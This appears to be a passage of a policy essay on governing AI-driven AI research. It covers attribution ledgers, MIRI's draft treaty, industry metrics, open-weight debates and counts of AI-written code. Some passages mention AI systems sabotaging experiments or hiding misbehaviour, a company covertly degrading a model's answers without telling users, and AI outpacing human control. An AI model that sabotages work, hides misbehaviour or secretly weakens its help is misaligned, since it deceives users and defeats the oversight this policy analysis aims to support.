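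The duplicate entry becomes a mistake when a regulator combines the ledgers to find out how much AI has contributed to the industry. Multiplying the two totals counts the routine twice and gives about 2.19, instead of the 1.99 or so from counting it once. If the firm that wrote the routine also uses it, its ledger includes the same gain a third time, as own use.

The objection about double counting therefore applies to an industry total but not to a limit on each developer. A regulator that wanted both could keep a register that lists each contribution once, with the names of everyone who adopted it. Even then, 1.99 would be the combined value of the distinct contributions, not the speed-up of any actual model.

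### How small items escape

Suppose D also adopts 20 small AI-written fixes from the commons, each with a multiplier of 1.015. None reaches the minimum of 1.02, so the ledger still shows 1.66. But if the gains multiply without overlapping, the fixes multiply the total by about 1.35, bringing the true figure to about 2.24.

Real improvements can be this small. The 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found gave a combined speed-up of 11%, an average of about half a per cent each. If every change helped at least a little, no more than ten of them could have been worth 1% alone. A minimum of 1% would therefore exclude at least half of the changes if D entered them separately, but include them all if D entered them as one item. Producers could split up improvements to stay below the minimum, though many already publish in pieces because small changes are easier to review.

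D could instead measure all the small items together, by training one model with the whole group and another without it. That would take two runs rather than 40 and would also account for any overlap within the group. However, D would still have to know which fixes AI had helped to write, and small fixes are the least likely to be carefully recorded.

### What carbon accounts have shown

Companies already report emissions that come from other organisations' work. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers its direct emissions, scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other emissions along its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. D's inherited gain resembles the supplier part of scope 3.

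Under the protocol, more than one company may count the same scope 3 emissions, as when a manufacturer and a retailer both include the lorry that carries goods between them. Each can use its figure to manage its own value chain, but the standard warns against adding the figures up to find a region's total. The same warning would apply to D's and E's ledgers.

*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) proposed dividing emissions between suppliers and buyers so that their shares would add up to the actual total. This is more practical for steel than for code. A supplier can sell a given tonne of steel to only one buyer, but any number of developers can copy a routine and each get the full benefit.

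Estimated data has been a serious weakness of scope 3 reporting. Companies often do not know their suppliers' emissions, so they multiply what they spent by an industry average. A company that switches to a cleaner supplier at the same price then reports the same emissions as before. D could similarly give every AI-filtered dataset an average multiplier, but an excellent dataset and a useless one would then have the same entry.

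Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, adjusted technology companies' emissions reports for missing activities and inconsistent figures, and found that the reports omitted about half of total emissions. These companies had a published standard to follow and a relatively well-understood quantity to estimate, so the first AI ledgers would probably be less complete.

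The protocol's general standard for companies also explains why a minimum size saves less work than it seems to. To show that a source is below the minimum, a company must first measure it, which is most of the work. D would have the same problem with its 20 fixes unless it measured them as a group.

Carbon is much easier to account for in one respect. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same amount in every company's books, and researchers can check national totals against fuel statistics and atmospheric measurements. The value of an AI contribution can differ between developers. For example, D's dataset may be worth 1.25 to D and 1.05 to a developer whose data was already good. There is also no independent total to check everyone's ledgers against.

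Lawmakers have treated scope 3 figures cautiously. California's SB 253, as passed in 2023, requires large companies to report them but sets no cap, and it protects companies from penalties for misstatements made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. This is some evidence that estimates of this quality can support public reporting. An attribution threshold would need more reliable estimates, because a developer could have to stop training when its total passed 1.5.

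### Small maintainers and large developers

Many of the people who would have to supply the records are already overworked volunteers. In the survey Carter reports, 64% of maintainers of large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. For projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code quality as the main concern. A maintainer in this position might reasonably refuse to document the inputs of every patch for a company's calculation of its compute multiplier.

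Supporters reply that only large developers would need to keep ledgers. SB 53 already has a revenue threshold for its main duties, and SB 253 applies only to companies with revenue above $1 billion. A hobbyist could keep publishing code as before, and a large developer that adopted the code would investigate its origin, measure its effect and pay for that work. Coding tools could also write most of the markers automatically, as Ryabitsev's experiment suggests.

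This answers much of the objection, but large companies tend to pass such work on. Under scope 3 rules they send questionnaires to their suppliers, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting what they could demand from smaller businesses. A rule for AI ledgers could similarly protect maintainers by requiring the large developer to make its own estimate when a maintainer does not answer, though more of the ledger would then rest on estimates.

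Restricting the duty to large developers also exempts many that depend most on the commons. A company with thousands of its own agents can produce more of its improvements internally than D can. If D's revenue is below the cut-off, D keeps no ledger and nobody counts its inherited gain of 1.44. Supporters can accept this if smaller developers stay well behind the frontier, but that becomes less likely as the shared material becomes more useful.

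## The case for limits on the research ecosystem as a whole

A limit on the whole field would cover D whatever its revenue, and the regulator would not have to determine who or what produced D's gains. Supporters argue that if more capable models are dangerous, they are just as dangerous when a person wrote the training routine as when an AI agent did. The 20 small fixes that fell below the minimum in D's ledger would still affect how fast models improve, so a limit on that speed would cover them too. Attribution also requires estimating how much progress would have happened without AI, which becomes harder as fewer researchers work without it.

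The argument works only for people who want to slow AI progress in general. Someone who objects to AI systems improving AI systems, but not to people doing the same research, would think a limit on the whole field restricts a lot of harmless work.

### A draft treaty on training and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a strict version of such a limit as a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it.

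The draft limits training by the number of computing operations:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, also gives a limit of 10^23 for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. D's run of 7 × 10^25, from the example about California's law, would be 70 times too large, so D could not train its model even if it borrowed nothing.

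Compute limits weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10^22 operations, and without permission, what takes 10^24 now. The same research attributes a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer alone, and a jump of that size could come with little warning. Anyone can use a published improvement, so the draft restricts research as well as training.

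Article VIII covers four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites in ways that would escape monitoring, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. Officials in the technical body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available for review. Banned research would have to stop. Governments would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it and could not assist it, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

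### What would happen to D's borrowed items

Article VIII defines research by its likely effect, so a ban on a training method would cover a paper about it whether a person or an AI system wrote the paper. Governments would have to stop "any entity" from doing banned research, which presumably means the person or company that runs the AI system. A disclosure marker would not change whether the ban applied, so maintainers would have no reason to leave one out.

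It is harder to say which of D's items the article would restrict. It covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. D's routine, with a multiplier of 1.10, probably does neither. The dataset has a multiplier of 1.25, but a filtered dataset may not count as a training method. In the notes that accompany the article, however, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which would include all three items.

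Another version of the article, *Article VIII* on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models that would raise their capability or efficiency. It has neither of the two qualifying adverbs, so a commit that made a shared training library 1% faster could count as restricted research.

A field-wide limit therefore removes the difficulty of working out what AI contributed, but it requires officials to predict what a piece of research will contribute, often before anyone has tried it at scale, which is also difficult. The narrow wording would miss small improvements that add up, such as D's 20 fixes, while the broad wording would affect much of the ordinary work on shared libraries.

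Scher and colleagues address this problem with a permanent office, the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the boundaries as the field changes. They compare it to the US agency that decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. Researchers would at least have someone to ask, but the answer could change after they had started a project.

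### How inspectors would check

The draft's checks on training depend on chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. According to MIRI, developers planning a training run between the two limits would submit their code, data and expected compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run.

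Inspectors would also confirm that the run used only approved methods, perhaps from a list. This is the draft's best answer to the problem of inherited gains. If a smaller developer wanted to use D's AI-written routine in a permitted run, inspectors would only need to see that it was not on the list, without knowing who had written it or how much it helped. A new method would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

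Small experiments would escape these checks. The 700 experiments that Karpathy's agent ran on a small language model would probably fit under both the compute limit and the chip limit. To find such research, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum. Countries could also request up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites in any one country, with access within 24 hours.

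Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. But the number of people is a worse guide to research capacity when each can direct many AI agents. A small team with permission to run an existing model could use it to search for better training methods, and inspectors would have to distinguish this from other uses of the same chips.

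The draft acknowledges that checking how people use an existing model is much harder than checking whether they are training a new one. It treats the problem as manageable partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the research much. The share of research that Anthropic now leaves mostly to Claude suggests that this is no longer true. The draft's verification plan would therefore be harder to carry out today, as Scher and colleagues warned would happen if governments waited.

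### Watching industry totals

Governments could take a milder approach by collecting figures on the whole industry and acting only when the totals changed sharply. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for four of their 14 proposed metrics, possibly as industry-wide aggregates so that no company's figures can be singled out.

| Metric | What companies would report | Other reasons it could rise |
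|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI is involved in choosing research priorities, starting training runs and releasing models | Staff consult AI more often without changing their decisions |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases where AI systems sabotaged experiments or hid misbehaviour, and how serious they were | Companies get better at detecting such cases |
| Distribution of compute | How much computing goes to each research activity, including running AI models internally | Companies generate more synthetic data or test their models more |
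| Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all AI research spending | Chips become more expensive, or training runs become larger |

A government could use these figures to judge how much the industry relies on AI and whether oversight is under strain, but they would not measure how fast models improve. A trigger based on the speed of improvement would need a metric such as the yearly fall in the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance, which Chan and colleagues suggest reporting for each company or for the whole industry. They propose the metrics as evidence for decisions and do not set a level at which governments should act.

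Suppose a government started from the 3-fold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite and set the trigger at 9-fold, which is double the rate on a logarithmic scale. Everything D inherited would count because it reduces the compute D needs, and so would the small fixes. If people working without AI published an idea that brought a 7.2-fold improvement, as the transformer did, the total could reach about 22-fold and set off the trigger. A regulator concerned only with AI self-improvement would call this a false alarm, but supporters of a limit on the whole field would say the trigger had worked, since capabilities had jumped.

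Averages can also hide the company that matters most. If one of five equally weighted developers improved 9-fold in a year and the others stayed at 3-fold, the industry's geometric average would be only about 3.7-fold. To notice one company pulling ahead, a government would need each company's figures, at least in confidence. The government would also miss developers abroad and any company outside the reporting system, even if they had used the same published research.

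### Proposals to pace the field

In 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responded with a plan that would take effect only if automated research became dangerous enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would define unacceptable levels of risk in advance. If a system exceeded one, the government would consider encouraging companies to move researchers and compute from automated AI research to safety work, defences and wider use of existing models.

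This trigger depends on the risk from automated research, so applying it still requires some judgement about what AI is doing, though not an estimate of the percentage of credit it deserves. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, and they favour preparation over immediate limits. One bill they describe, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require reports on internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could materially accelerate AI research. This requirement would depend on the capability of one company's model, not on industry totals.

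Their advice on shared research is almost the opposite of MIRI's. They want frontier companies to publish more about the science of AI progress again, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020, but would not legally require it. They argue that publication would hardly change who is ahead, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the relevant industry-level metrics. They make an exception for some new breakthroughs.

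This addresses competition between the leaders better than it addresses the speed of the field. Publishing something every leading company already knows helps those companies little but may help hundreds of smaller developers. In defending Anthropic's redactions, McCandlish raised a worry about handing out a roadmap. That worry applies more to recent methods than to aggregate figures.

Anthropic has supported the option of a slowdown across the field. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the company would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause by one company would mostly change which company leads, so several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

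### Hosts of code, models and papers

To slow the spread of improvements as well as their use in large training runs, a government could put duties on the sites where people share them. GitHub could remove a repository, Hugging Face could remove a model or dataset, and an archive could remove a paper. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin restricting research by limiting its publication and funding. Their draft forbids governments from "hosting" or "publishing" banned research but does not explain how a private website should recognise it. "Hosting" might even refer to laboratories rather than servers.

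The volume of material would make it difficult to check everything in advance. By mid-2026, GitHub was receiving 275 million commits a week, according to Anthropic. A filter that wrongly flagged one commit in 10,000 would produce about 27,500 false alarms a week. An efficiency improvement can also look like any other edit. Hosts could more realistically respond to notices about particular items. But by then, other developers might have copied the code, and removing the original would not remove the copies.

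Papers are fewer and easier to read, but a ban on publishing a method does not stop its author from emailing it to friends. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, accepts that some people might form underground networks, but argues that a law would still deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. It gives no evidence for this percentage. The more general claim that illegal research would lose most of its funding and staff is easier to believe.

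### Suppliers of AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models can intervene before an AI-made contribution exists. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. On 9 June 2026, the company added a technical control when it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most capable model at the time.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Fable's original system card, which described safeguards against requests for frontier language-model development, such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for instance by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, and would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

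Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led work at the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo 3, called the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the claim that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, Goldman reported the next day in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Under Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers such requests in Anthropic's apps, and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect to Fable through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they choose the older model as a substitute.

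Anthropic said it was concerned about accelerating AI development overall, especially by helping developers who might not have comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious the risk was. This concern is about the whole field, but the control covers only Anthropic's customers, who can still use another company's model or download one with published weights. It also doesn't affect AI-made contributions already in the commons.

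Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, accused Anthropic of letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Anthropic's system card confirms the first part, reporting extensive internal use of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, before release. Examples include an investigation into steering a model's behaviour and improvements to a system for testing models. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

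In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, roughly quadrupled their output, although Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

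"Sabotage" fairly described the hidden safeguards that weakened answers, but it fits the later version poorly because users now know when they are getting a different model. Anthropic also said that the controls should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But the difference in access remains. In a thread that Willison quotes, Howard argued that a leading company that wants to slow progress should keep its own staff from using its best model and give everyone else access. He said the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but this holds only until the others catch up, when they could use the model to build a better one. Howard himself opposes slowing AI self-improvement and would prefer to open it up.

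Governments can also act through suppliers, sometimes bluntly, although nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

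### Objections to restricting research

The most obvious drawback is the loss of open science. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit fails without them, because better methods would eventually let ordinary computers train dangerous models, and monitoring those computers would be far more intrusive. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, though they concede that these may have to be somewhat broad within AI. Those who favor leaving the commons open dispute whether the benefits justify this loss.

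A ban on publishing training methods would also face a legal difficulty in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. The closest test of whether this kind of secrecy violates the right to free speech came in 1979, when a publication planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same question for many more people.

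Critics also doubt that any agreement could cover enough countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore seeks nearly universal membership, denies AI chips to countries that stay out, and allows sanctions or, as a last resort, military action against a project to build superintelligence. It also holds each member responsible for its part of a project spread over several countries.

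None of this prevents a researcher in a non-member country from posting a better training method online. Members could refuse to approve runs that used it, but they would have to rely on the chip restrictions to stop others from using it. Those restrictions work best against projects that need thousands of chips, so each efficiency gain published outside the agreement would weaken them. Anthropic also warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and Fist and colleagues write that no technology for verifying AI use is yet mature. The draft is meant to avoid depending on such technology by putting inspectors in data centres and requiring operators to switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify.

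A system that tracks researchers and chips could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose shared international control and narrowly defined powers as protections. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement. MIRI suggests starting with domestic tracking of AI hardware and research, limited exchanges of information between the United States and China, and work on verification, with binding limits to follow.

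## The case for leaving the commons open

People who would leave the commons open want anyone to be free to publish and use AI-made contributions. D would not need a ledger for its routine, dataset and schedule, and the people who published them would not need permission. Someone can hold this view and still want to restrict a model that could help build a biological weapon, as long as the restriction depends on what the model can do and would be the same if people had written all its code.

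### Outside checks and safety research

Outsiders can check only the work they can see. The Allen Institute published its data and the scores from its trial with GPT-4.1's edits, so others can test or dispute the comparison. METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic matters far more, but Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning behind it. The founders of Base Labs, a group that studies how to train models, promise in *A note from the lab* to publish "without exception", including negative results. They argue that closed science cuts off correction from outside, "the one mechanism that has ever made knowledge reliable".

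But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. Many maintainers already struggle to review the code they receive, and weights reveal little about how a developer made them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which favours open release for research, concedes that outsiders cannot reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. They also need the data and the training code, which many developers do not release, although Olmo 3's did.

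Safety researchers use the same releases. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and customers who rent a model over the internet don't get them. With the weights, researchers can also attack a model more forcefully to find its weaknesses, according to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes additional benefits when developers share data, code and evaluation tools. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own at Cornell.

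A ban on publishing AI-made contributions would damage this work. Olmo 3's training data includes reasoning written by OpenAI's models, so the Allen Institute could not have released the full data under such a ban. Anyone studying how the data shaped the model would have had an incomplete record. A rule that only required D to count its inherited gains would do much less harm, because researchers could still download everything.

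Open models can also be useful in an emergency. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a cyberattack that users of a closed model launched by accident. Guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defenders, but an open-weight model did help. One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, but this one shows that restricting access can hurt defenders.

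### Concentration of power

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more worried about who controls AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) points out that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. A few companies can therefore decide who works at the frontier and on what. He objects to Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable mainly because the company assumed the decision was its to make.

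Automated research could make this worse, because a company can use each improved model to develop the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine the possibility that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that existing checks on states and companies work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that such an acceleration could let someone do so. They also suggest that the spread of capabilities could help preserve the checks.

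However, publication may not do much to close an existing gap. Suppose the leading company trains with 100 units of compute and D with 10. A new public routine with a multiplier of 1.10 raises them to the equivalent of 110 and 11, so the leader is still 10 times ahead. If the leader had already been using the routine in secret, it would have been 11 times ahead, and publication would bring that back to 10. So sharing mostly keeps the gap from growing, and it helps followers most when they receive something the leader already had.

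Nathan Lambert, who criticised Anthropic's limits on Fable, does not believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones, according to Turing Post. He values open models as "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", because they allow exploration that companies can't really nurture. This claim is more modest than Konwinski's and probably easier to defend. Open releases also leave much of a company's power in place. *Open AI in the Wild* cites earlier work that found most open releases do not give outsiders a share of the profits or a say in how developers run the technology.

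### Howard's proposal

In a thread of 10 June 2026, which Willison reproduces, Jeremy Howard responded to the Fable limits by suggesting that the leading company keep its best model out of its own frontier research while everyone else has access to it. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but was challenging companies that say they want one while using their own best model to build the next. He argued that his rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

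The frontier would stop advancing only until a follower caught up, which might not take long. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to be only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. If a follower is six months behind and both companies have been improving 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the leader is ahead by a factor of 3. If the leader stopped improving, the follower would catch up in six months at its old pace, or in three months if access to the top model doubled its rate of progress.

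Once the follower was ahead, the restriction would apply to it instead, and the former leader could use the new top model. The companies would take turns advancing the frontier. Progress would continue, though it might be slower than in the present race, since whichever company was ahead would have to work without the best model.

The leader would not have to stop either, because Howard's rule covers only its top model. Its researchers could keep working with an older model or without AI, and they could adopt what the followers published. If followers used the top model to produce D's three borrowed items, the leader would get the same gain of 1.44 without using that model.

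To prevent this, the leader would also have to refuse AI-made contributions from others, and someone would have to track which ones those were. Supporters of an open commons want to avoid that. The proposal therefore works best as a slowdown if the followers keep their methods secret, which is the opposite of what Howard wants.

His point about power is stronger. Rivals would get the best available tool, and the leader would lose part of its advantage even if frontier capabilities kept advancing. But the leader would have a strong reason not to release its best model or enter it in the public rankings, so an inspector would need to know about internal models too.

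### Research behind closed doors

Restricting publication could also make companies more secretive without reducing their use of AI. If a company's agents found a better way to filter data, and the company needed approval to publish the method but not to use it, the company could use it and keep it secret. Other developers would not benefit from the method, but outsiders would also know less about what AI was contributing. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that companies use the relevant AI systems internally first, and that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it.

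Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were in academia, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

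According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who clearly answered a question about models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Twelve interviewees mentioned that a release could help competitors, and ten that companies would rather use scarce compute for their own research. Ten mentioned the pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors as a reason to release.

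The abstract also lists concentration of power and progress behind closed doors as the most frequent concerns, but Field and colleagues found concern about concentration of power in only six transcripts. Interviewees worried in 18 transcripts that automated research would amplify other risks, and in 17 that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. The sample was not random and Field alone devised the categories, so small differences between these counts mean little, though the difference between 17 and six is harder to dismiss.

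The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which the study defines as limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. An attribution threshold would be one example. Critics said that a precise limit tends to become a poor measure of the risk it is supposed to represent, and that verifying compliance would be very hard. They also worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and that one set too late would be useless.

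Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, but the size of this group is unclear. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, whereas the results identify five who clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that all the interviewees agreed on the need for visibility. These accounts are compatible, because someone can want both transparency and red lines, but only the count of five concerns which of the two participants preferred.

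Transparency is also possible without an open commons. Interviewees most often proposed mandatory reports on research automation, more visibility into internal use of models, and meaningful human oversight. Chan, Winter and colleagues similarly recommend that companies report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. A company could give the government all this in confidence without publishing its training methods. The study therefore gives good reasons to worry about secrecy, but weaker support for unrestricted publication as the remedy.

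### Who pays for openness

Large companies have also defended open models. In July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter warning that a few closed models create single points of failure and can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories also defend distillation, one way AI-made contributions spread, as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". They distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

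*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed by early August. Anthropic, which had not signed, replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Both sides have money at stake. Artzi points out that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert (2026) explains in *Interconnects* that Nvidia benefits when many companies develop AI, because a few dominant customers would design their own chips and reduce its profits. The arguments may still be sound despite these interests, but a long list of corporate signatures is weak evidence for them.

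Artzi also raises a practical problem. Open-source software depends mainly on contributed labour, whereas training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. If open developers distil closed models, as some accuse them of doing, closed companies are paying part of the development costs. An open commons could then depend on the same companies whose concentrated power it is supposed to balance.

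Konwinski proposes a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with frontier-scale compute. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

### The cost of faster spread

The main objection to openness is that it also spreads gains faster. A better training routine reaches careless developers as easily as careful ones, and both can build on it. The interview study itself supports this concern, since nearly three times as many interviewees worried about AI outpacing people as about concentration of power.

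Publication is also hard to reverse. The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains that people who run a model on their own computers can avoid usage limits, output filters and the risk of losing access. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi argues that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks while allowing anyone to post any open model on Hugging Face.

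Defenders reply that secrecy delays rivals only briefly. Three of Field's interviewees doubted that companies could keep an advantage to themselves, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. This argument is plausible for small improvements that several groups are close to finding, but less so for a rare breakthrough, where a delay could matter more.

Defenders of an open commons also argue that wide access helps people protect themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues offer some support for this in cybersecurity, where attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. So a faster commons could be tolerable for cybersecurity but dangerous for biology.

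Some supporters of openness accept exceptions. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers may release a model more or less openly depending on the safety they have demonstrated and the risks in context. Such a system could restrict a dangerous model without requiring anyone to establish whether AI helped to make it.

But it would do little about the pace of research. D's training routine is harmless by itself and would pass any reasonable safety review. So would thousands of similar items that together make every developer faster. How much faster depends on how strongly each developer's gains add to the others'. People who would leave the commons open have to accept that extra speed, or show that defences and public institutions would speed up enough to match it.

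## How much AI-written code reaches shared software

How much speed developers gain from one another depends partly on how much AI-made material enters the commons. If very little does, D's inherited gain of 1.44 is unrealistic, and a rule about each developer's own AI use would cover nearly everything. Code is the easiest material to count because every commit to a public project leaves a record, and some records include a marker disclosing AI use.

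### Widely used packages

The most useful counts cover software that other software depends on. In 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-used packages in sixteen registries (the catalogues that programmers install packages from), the share of commits with an AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These markers include an AI agent listed as author, an AI co-author line, an "Assisted-by" line that names an AI tool, and a tool's own form of attribution.

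Most of the increase came early in 2026. Co-author lines from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appeared on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March, while those from Cursor and Copilot remained rare. Anthropic had released two new models in February, so heavier use is a more likely explanation than a general change in disclosure habits. The overall rate passed 5% in March and stayed between about 4.6% and 5.3% through July.

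The registries that matter most to D are PyPI, the main registry for Python, and Conda, which is popular in scientific computing. Over the year to 29 July 2026, the marked share was 2.57% for PyPI packages and 3.31% for Conda packages, though many of these packages have nothing to do with machine learning. In the full set, ten repositories supplied 41% of the marked commits and a hundred supplied 85%, while the median active repository had none. D could therefore inherit a lot of visibly AI-written code or almost none, depending on which packages it uses.

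RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* gives a much lower figure. The analyst firm checked about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in fifteen heavily used projects of various sizes, favouring ones written in C. Fewer than 1% of the commits listed an AI agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. Nearly half the projects had no such commits, and two projects supplied 73% of them.

The choice of projects explains most of the difference. Over the same six months, RedMonk's two kinds of marker appear on 0.54% of non-merge commits in its fifteen projects and on 3.57% in the wider set. Adding the other two kinds of marker raises these figures only to 1.05% and 4.13%. The wider set includes many smaller, newer and company-run projects, whereas RedMonk's sample leans towards long-established C software.

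C projects seem slower to adopt coding agents. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories in October 2026 for files that give instructions to agents. Such files existed in 13.0% of C repositories and 40.8% of those in TypeScript, a language common in web development. Policy also matters. The Linux kernel is a C project too, and about a tenth of its recent patches carried the AI tag while the maintainers still required it.

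### All of public GitHub

Counts for GitHub as a whole vary far more. In AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), Claude Code's share of public commits rose from 0.7% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March, while total commits doubled. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the December edition of a coding agent index, samples pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge or refuse.

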